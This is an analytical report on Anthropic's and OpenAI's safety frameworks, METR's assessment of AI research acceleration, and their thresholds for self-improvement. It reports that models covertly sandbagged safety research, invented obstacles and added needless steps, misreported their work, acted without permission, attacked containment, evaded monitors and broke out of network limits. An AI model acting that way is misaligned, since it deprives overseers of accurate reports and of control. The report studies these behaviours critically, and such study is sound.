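Because progress in AI compounds, doubling its rate can require more than doubling the speed of research on algorithms. In the policy's own example, a developer ordinarily triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together increase "effective" scale ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient within the year, which would have taken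 three years at the old rate. Research on algorithms therefore has to go three times as fast for progress as a whole to go twice as fast.

A company can double its researchers' productivity without reaching the threshold, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Some of the research will have to wait for computing power or will yield diminishing improvements.

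To meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy, progress must be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has actually sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

On July 8, 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold to settle a difficult case, in which help from AI only offsets a slowdown in progress from other causes. Research would then be much faster than it would be without AI, but its overall pace would stay the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

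The revision makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it would miss a company that came to depend on AI for most of its research while progress stayed steady. That company's models would have many opportunities to sabotage the research or the evidence about their own safety. The policy deals with that danger separately, under its threshold for misaligned systems.

### The August Risk Report

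Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests, which set models research tasks, had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the company to learn much more from them. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of how fast its research was going.

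Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

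Readers of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, though its staff privately thought it might already have crossed it. This matters because the company's duties depend on the answer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, nonetheless praised the company for revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. Both judgments seem fair, because Anthropic disclosed much more than it had to but gave the public a firmer answer on this question than its staff had privately.

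### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic invited METR to examine the question, and METR's staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and conducted about fifteen employee interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyze data. The reviewers saw internal figures on training, computing power and staffing, as well as test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for future ones.

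METR published its findings on November 5. Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This meant the company had made roughly two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

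Much of this depends on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that Anthropic made one sudden jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He considers that a valid reading of the public data if only the released models are considered.

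Other reasonable methods gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case an ordinary recovery would look like an acceleration.

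Employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the speed of the whole company, a distinction Anthropic also makes in its policy.

METR's best guess was that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though this estimate too was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think they could account for how long it had lasted.

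These figures do not settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, the rate would have risen to about 1.18 without AI. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as Anthropic could have expected without AI, well short of double. If the true acceleration is 3, the same calculation gives about 2.1, just over double. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. The policy is loose enough to support either answer, and the answer depends almost as much on the choice of baseline as on the data.

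METR saw no major obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal.

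Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

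This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but Anthropic could use it at every later stage, because evidence about how fast AI research is going will always include evidence about how to speed it up. A reviewer with full access and a right to publish its conclusions partly solves this problem. Anthropic could go further by letting several independent groups see the same material, so that the public would not depend on one organization's interpretation.

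METR also examined the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

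A model can cross the threshold and still pose a low risk, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of an acceleration, before it produces systems that are dangerous in themselves. A late warning undermines that purpose. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by July 15, it took almost four months to say so, and at twice the previous pace of progress it would have made about eight months' worth in that time.

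### The filings and the system card

In a prospectus amendment on November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two documents on November 5. In the second amendment, on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not based this on its observations of current models.

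Anthropic wrote in its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes all three documents and points out that the card and the filing are compatible, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

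The policy allows for this, because under the acceleration route Anthropic only has to "expect" a doubling. That is sensible for an early warning, since a company that waited to measure a doubling over several generations of models could be far into the acceleration before it acted. But outsiders cannot check a forecast about unreleased models, and the filing contains no number they could compare with later results.

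The announcement also came in an unusual place, since the policy uses Risk Reports to tell the public about thresholds, and the next one was not yet due. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. The company therefore had a strong legal reason to be accurate about its position before its safety policy required a report. On November 5, McCandlish had promised a separate report within weeks on the speed of progress and on where Anthropic stood under the policy.

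### What the policy required

Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, drawing on Gizmodo, reported that the threshold had activated Anthropic's safety protocols. This makes the policy sound more automatic than it is, because meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

Reaching the threshold does trigger several measures that Anthropic says it will take. It will research how to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. Under what it calls "eyes on everything", it will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training that conflicts with the published constitution for its models. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their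 internal workings and testing whether its auditing methods can be fooled.

Anthropic had completed the remaining safeguard on the list, the automated search for jailbreaks, five weeks before the announcement. The policy does not make further development conditional on finishing the other safeguards. Most of their deadlines are in the Roadmap, which Anthropic can change.

It is unclear whether the rule on external review applies. That rule requires a review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic tentatively judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, and based the November 10 determination on future models rather than current ones. The company may therefore have met the threshold without having a model that would trigger the review.

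The definitions fit together poorly because the replacement route describes what a model can do, while the acceleration route describes how fast the whole company is moving, which doesn't require any particular model to cross a threshold. A natural fix would be to require external review of every Risk Report from the date of the determination.

The timing would also have mattered in August. If Anthropic had concluded that its July models had crossed the threshold, and the redactions were serious enough, it would have needed outside reviewers for the whole Risk Report and would have asked them to comment within 30 days. METR's voluntary review covered only the section on automated research and came out almost twelve weeks after the report. Outside review can be useful even when it isn't required. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of the February report and expected Anthropic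 to revise the public text afterwards.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead applies if it has built a highly capable model or "will imminently develop" one. But Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That would be hard to show in November 2026, given how close together Amodei considers the leading American companies to be. OpenAI was publicly aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, sixteen months later. That target does not prove that OpenAI will have one soon, but it is far from clear evidence that it will not.

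The other promise to delay requires strong evidence that all such competitors have adequate safeguards. Anthropic has not announced that either condition holds. On the public evidence, neither promise applied, because Anthropic was in a close race with developers whose safeguards it could not confirm were adequate.

Anthropic's firm duties were therefore mostly about disclosure. Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 and must discuss whether the company has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the corresponding safety standard. The 30-day rule for significantly riskier internal models could require a separate analysis sooner. Employees were using at least one unreleased model in October, but Anthropic itself decides whether such a model is significantly riskier.

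### What Anthropic chose to do

Anthropic did considerably more than this. It delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also assigned more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Mathur reports that they joined dozens whom the company had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models.

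It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make them harder to steal, and started replacing outside software with its own. Before adopting a major new algorithm, its staff now assess whether the algorithm is safe and whether people will still be able to monitor the models trained with it. This assessment matters for automated research because a faster algorithm could produce models whose reasoning is harder to follow.

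Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can help build others. The wait comes at the right point, because a model with hidden faults could do the most lasting damage by shaping its successors, and the wait gives people time to test it first. But two weeks is short compared with the eleven weeks METR spent on its assessment, or the 60 to 90 days Amodei has suggested for a legal requirement.

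| Step | Standing under the policy |
|---|---|
| Delaying pre-training by at least six weeks | Voluntary, unless Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead |
| Moving staff to safety work | Voluntary |
| Waiting 14 days before new models help build others | Voluntary |
| Building restricted computing clusters | Voluntary in this form; the policy calls for ambitious security research |
| Logging and analyzing all critical AI development | Planned for this threshold |
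| Finding jailbreaks better than the bounty program | Planned for this threshold; completed October 6 |
| Reporting on the threshold in the next Risk Report | Required by mid-February 2027 |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as a demonstration of the laws he would like to see. He hopes to formalize them over time. Until then, Anthropic can shorten the wait or end the delay without breaking its policy.

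An if-then commitment is supposed to make a developer act when it would rather not, but this one required little. Anthropic slowed down anyway, at some commercial cost, while preparing to sell shares. That supports its claim that it takes the danger seriously, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a delay had to last a year or if a rival were about to overtake it.

### Would anything make Anthropic stop?

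Anthropic's conduct in November falls short of the Future of Life Institute's standard, which calls for clear halting criteria and defenses finished in advance. Anthropic expects to have models that meet the threshold before it finishes important parts of its security work, and it has not said what finding would lead it to extend a six-week delay indefinitely.

Mowshowitz objects more fundamentally. He thinks that a simple extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it came that quickly, it would probably kill everyone. He writes that companies could choose to stop, or governments could stop them. METR's findings did not surprise him, because people inside the laboratories had been warning for some time that progress was speeding up. Others had expected much less, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a speedup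 of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this argument. METR's estimate covers one company over one year, and research could run into limits that nobody has yet seen. But a plan for existential risk can't assume such limits will appear in time, and METR had looked for them and found none.

Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely if they slow down enough. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". According to Playtech.ro, Anthropic's founders also told investors that developing AI safely might require slowing the growth of its abilities, particularly when AI is driving that growth.

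The promise to stop goes further than anything in the current policy because it does not depend on what competitors do. But Amodei made it in an essay, and he did not say what evidence would change his mind. The policy's industry column already contains a possible criterion, a strong argument that a developer's models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic could promise not to let new models do large-scale autonomous research until outside reviewers had accepted that argument. This would cover the danger from its own models even in a close race, and Anthropic could keep the promise without knowing anything about its rivals.

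## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its plans for superintelligence

OpenAI still has a general promise to pause, which Anthropic has given up. Under its Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the higher of two danger levels, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system with weaker protections. OpenAI sets out its longer-term plans in other documents, and it increasingly expects AI to do the safety work.

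The latest published version of the framework is Version 2, from April 2025. Most of it dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy new laws. That framework depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while the Preparedness Framework applies regardless of them.

### Two danger levels

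OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

| Category | High | Safeguards due at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Strong security; protections against misuse before release | Helps experts create dangerous new threats, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
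| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Strong security; protections against misuse before release, and against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Strong security | Fully automates AI research |

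The halt at Critical applies in all three categories.

Self-improvement has the shortest list of safeguards at High, although it is the category closest to loss of control. Security controls make a model harder to steal, but they do much less to stop it from sabotaging the research it is helping with. OpenAI partly fills this gap elsewhere in the framework by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any model at High or Critical.

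In such a report, OpenAI might argue that a model cannot act autonomously, that it reliably applies human values or follows instructions, that monitoring would catch harmful actions, or that the surrounding system prevents them. The first argument will no longer hold as models become more capable. OpenAI gives examples of evidence for each argument at the High level, but none at the Critical level.

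The framework also has few provisions for some abilities that could help an AI system escape human control. If a model can copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, OpenAI says it would make this a tracked category, so it would start setting thresholds only after finding the ability.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in version 2 because it thought the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed a response from all of society. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a response from society does not excuse OpenAI from making its own. In version 1, the Critical threshold for persuasion was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. That ability matters for existential risk because such a model could persuade people to remove the controls on it.

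### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, receives two reports on a model that reaches a threshold. The Capabilities Report contains the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but the framework does not require either to approve it in advance. OpenAI can therefore release a dangerous model without anyone outside management agreeing to it. OpenAI asks outsiders to test a model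 or its safeguards only when it thinks a release warrants this and suitable testing is available.

Management also has to interpret rules that are not always clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, could say only that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" requires protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and possibly California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

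### AI self-improvement, from test to decision

Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries that its safeguards may not keep up if AI research speeds up. It first assesses self-improvement with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest a model has reached a danger level. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for a deeper investigation by experts or outside evaluators.

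None of the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July 2026 reached the High level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In November, the company concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High but that its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had not. Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI released to the public, though the company has not ruled out that an internal model reached it earlier.

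Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests behind the decision:

- finding out why research experiments at OpenAI had failed, from their code and logs
- writing a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improving a trained model at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power
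- training a model on data from machine learning competitions

These tasks have clear scores, but OpenAI defines the High level by how much a model helps its researchers, so someone has to judge how well the scores reflect that help. Astra and Sol also scored almost the same on OpenAI's combined index of capabilities, though the company placed them on different sides of the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are incomplete on their own but good enough when combined with what staff learn from using the models.

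OpenAI then considered how a model at this level could cause severe harm. The model might corrupt research, for example by changing test results or misleading researchers about an experiment. Its work could look normal and do no immediate damage, but weaken the safety of later models. Research agents might also run without authorization. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behavior and strengthened containment during training and testing, which went beyond the security controls required at High. Astra was also Critical in cybersecurity, which required stronger protections. Mowshowitz welcomed the measures but did not expect them to be enough when it mattered most.

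A model would reach the Critical threshold if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it helped OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and kept this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. This speed measure would give a late warning, because after three months at five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would already have made 15 months' worth of progress. The superhuman researcher test might give an earlier warning, but it requires OpenAI to recognize research ability beyond that of its own staff.

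Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress, while OpenAI's is a fivefold increase, though the two companies use different baselines. A company moving at the speed METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026 would probably be well below OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold gives an earlier warning but mainly triggers research and disclosure, while OpenAI's requires a halt, which should have more force once it applies.

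### The first Critical model

The promise to halt was first tested in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after another of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

OpenAI stopped part of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was still on hold while smaller runs went ahead. Many other tasks involving Astra also had to wait until they met new security requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient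 for release. It released the model two days later.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise took effect. If it took effect with the formal finding on September 1, the company already had the safeguards it considered necessary and did not need to halt. But in 2025 OpenAI had applied its biological safeguards without definitive evidence that a model had High capability. The same caution would have meant stopping all development of Astra on August 7 until the company had specified its Critical safeguards. OpenAI accepted real costs and delays, but it did less than the plain wording of the promise suggests.

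OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it explained the safeguards in blog posts and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The safeguards include encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation from other systems, monitoring whenever the model uses tools, and alignment tests the model must pass before wider internal use. These measures are substantial, but OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical safeguards beforehand, so outsiders could not check whether it had met one.

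The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals were not the only safeguard. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, the company added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in these tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings.

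OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert was false. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity. On September 20, an internal research model got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

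### The clause on competitors

OpenAI may adjust its requirements for a kind of ability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical ability of that kind without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this claim.

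Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model it considered a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Experts disagreed about the new version of the framework overall, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

The main objection to the clause is that it could start the race to the bottom OpenAI says it wants to avoid. OpenAI promises to keep its protections stronger than the careless competitor's, but it could weaken them a great deal and still keep that promise. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one would set the level for all of them. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase is a stronger protection, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. Several developers could each decide that their own contribution was small while together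 they made the world much more dangerous.

The clause makes most sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from a competitor's model, restricting OpenAI's model may prevent little harm. The clause makes much less sense for self-improvement, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's models easier to control. Yet it covers all three categories and both danger levels. OpenAI lists the halt at Critical among its safeguard guidelines, so it could argue that the clause lets it relax the halt too. Limiting the clause to protections against misuse would remove this problem.

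OpenAI's condition is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI needs confirmation of what a rival has done, while Anthropic is no longer bound by its promise to delay once it believes a competitor will soon have a comparable model. But Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, whereas OpenAI leaves the decision to its executives.

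Competitors can also influence an ordinary release. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other developers' similar models and any public evidence of how well those developers protect them. OpenAI does not promise to disclose how much this affects a decision. In its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI did not mention competitors' models and relied on the strength of its own safeguards.

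### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet" the company's safety and alignment bar, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

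The public evidence suggests that OpenAI based this decision on a separate alignment standard, although the Preparedness Framework may have played a part. Neither Jain's published remarks nor OpenAI's later account attributes the decision to a threshold in the framework. In November the company cited only "our safety standards" and described new requirements for safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behavior. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions under this process, but OpenAI did not say whether it had reviewed this one.

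The framework could have led to the same result. If GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, like its predecessor, OpenAI needed safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself, and poor alignment would have weakened the case for release. But the framework sets thresholds only for a model's capabilities, and the problems Jain described concern its behavior.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it will delay a commercial product over alignment, even without a known catastrophe. What would make the company do so again is less clear, because its standard is not public. Mowshowitz notes from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Misleading reports were one reason OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem may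 have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have judged that other improvements outweighed it, but readers cannot tell which without seeing the standard.

### From safety frameworks to superintelligence

OpenAI set out its broader approach to alignment in its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*. It described AGI as arriving through a series of increasingly capable systems rather than in a single decisive moment. It expected to learn how to make each system safe partly by deploying the ones before it. It also wanted safety methods that become more effective as AI improves, and several layers of protection in case one fails.

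An incident described in 2026 gave this approach some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The approach works if early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to study, but a superintelligent system might fail in a way that is neither.

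The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to put less trust in any one protection. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models attack the systems that contain them. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and more on alignment once people are using the model. OpenAI says the new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company also expects AI to do most of its security work soon.

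These measures cover much of the technical part of a plan for existential risk, but they are a list of current practices and research goals. They do not show that alignment or control is likely to work for systems far more capable than people. The Preparedness Framework covers part of the transition because it has thresholds and a rule for stopping. The rule is incomplete because OpenAI can restart once it is satisfied with its safeguards, and it has not yet defined those safeguards for biology or self-improvement.

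OpenAI's plans for superintelligence are least detailed on governance. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes OpenAI's responsibility as guiding AI toward broad and lasting benefit. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI supported international approaches to preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop. These positions concern what governments and companies should do together. The Preparedness Framework has no rules for who would control a superintelligent system or how to stop OpenAI's own leaders from using one to gain power.

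OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system could fully automate AI research, it would reach Critical in self-improvement and trigger the halt. OpenAI has not set a public date for the safeguards. It wrote in the framework that it would need to have made significant progress on safety research and security by the time it reached High, a level GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached, but it did not specify how much progress would be enough.

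### When AI does the safety research

An automated researcher could make the alignment problem more urgent, but it could also help solve it. Its help depends on it doing safety research as well as it does other research, and GPT-6 Astra was worse at safety research than at other research.

OpenAI's staff first noticed the problem on August 20, 2026. Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps to safety projects, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One researcher studying sabotage by AI models made no progress with Astra for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

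OpenAI measured the effect with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden grading list in the safety versions and about 16 percent in the capability versions. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

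Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points after the researchers excluded them. It fell to 0.75 points only when they also excluded every case in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. In records of employees' ordinary work, the model explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 percent of safety tasks, compared with 0.11 percent of capabilities tasks. Such decisions were rare, but OpenAI's monitors missed most of the cases that staff had first reported.

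The simplest explanation is excessive caution. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams, who suggested that Astra found some tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50 percent, which fits this explanation. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or strategically obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the written reasoning.

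The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the automated graders in that training scored quietly reduced help somewhat higher than either a refusal or a complete answer, but the researchers could not establish that this caused the gap. The gap disappeared when they subtracted the effect of a particular training dataset from the finished model. However, training on that dataset alone did not reproduce the whole problem, so the cause remained uncertain.

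Even if the gap has an innocent cause, it would be a serious problem for a plan that relies on AI researchers. If a company gave safety and capabilities the same amount of AI labor, and progress matched the scores in this test, a year of safety research would achieve only about as much as seven and a half months of capabilities research. Real projects will not match the scores exactly, but a persistent gap would let capabilities pull ahead even if the company divided its resources equally.

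Misleading results could do more damage than slow ones. If Astra abandons a promising method without reporting it, researchers may conclude that the method does not work. If it omits cases from a safety test, they may overestimate how safe another model is. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports depend on this kind of evidence, so misleading results could affect decisions about later models.

Under the framework, OpenAI responds to models that underperform in tests by drawing out their full ability or assuming they are more capable than their scores suggest. That assumption makes danger ratings more cautious, but it doesn't help with safety research, because a company can't use a discovery its AI failed to make.

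Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, argued that such a surprise shows developers do not understand their models well enough to begin recursive self-improvement. The study does not show that Astra is hostile, and OpenAI found the problem, measured it and published the results. But it found the problem because people were working closely enough with the model to notice a stalled project and try another model. With an automated researcher, fewer people would follow each project, and OpenAI would have to make such comparisons routinely.

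## Google DeepMind's safety framework and its separate plan for AGI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has set out its approach to severe risks in two documents. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets rules for decisions about individual models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long research paper that Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at the company published in April 2025, describes how researchers might make AGI safe. The paper contains many methods for keeping control of a very capable model, while the framework contains few, but the paper has no rules about when the company must use them.

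Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. In late July 2026, its web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, listed version 3.1, from April 2026, as the newest. In October, the company still used that version's thresholds to assess its new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

### Critical capability levels and early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it works out the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. It gives no figure for how large a "severe" harm must be. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. OpenAI has stopped tracking persuasion, but Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for models that can systematically change people's beliefs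 and behavior in high-stakes situations.

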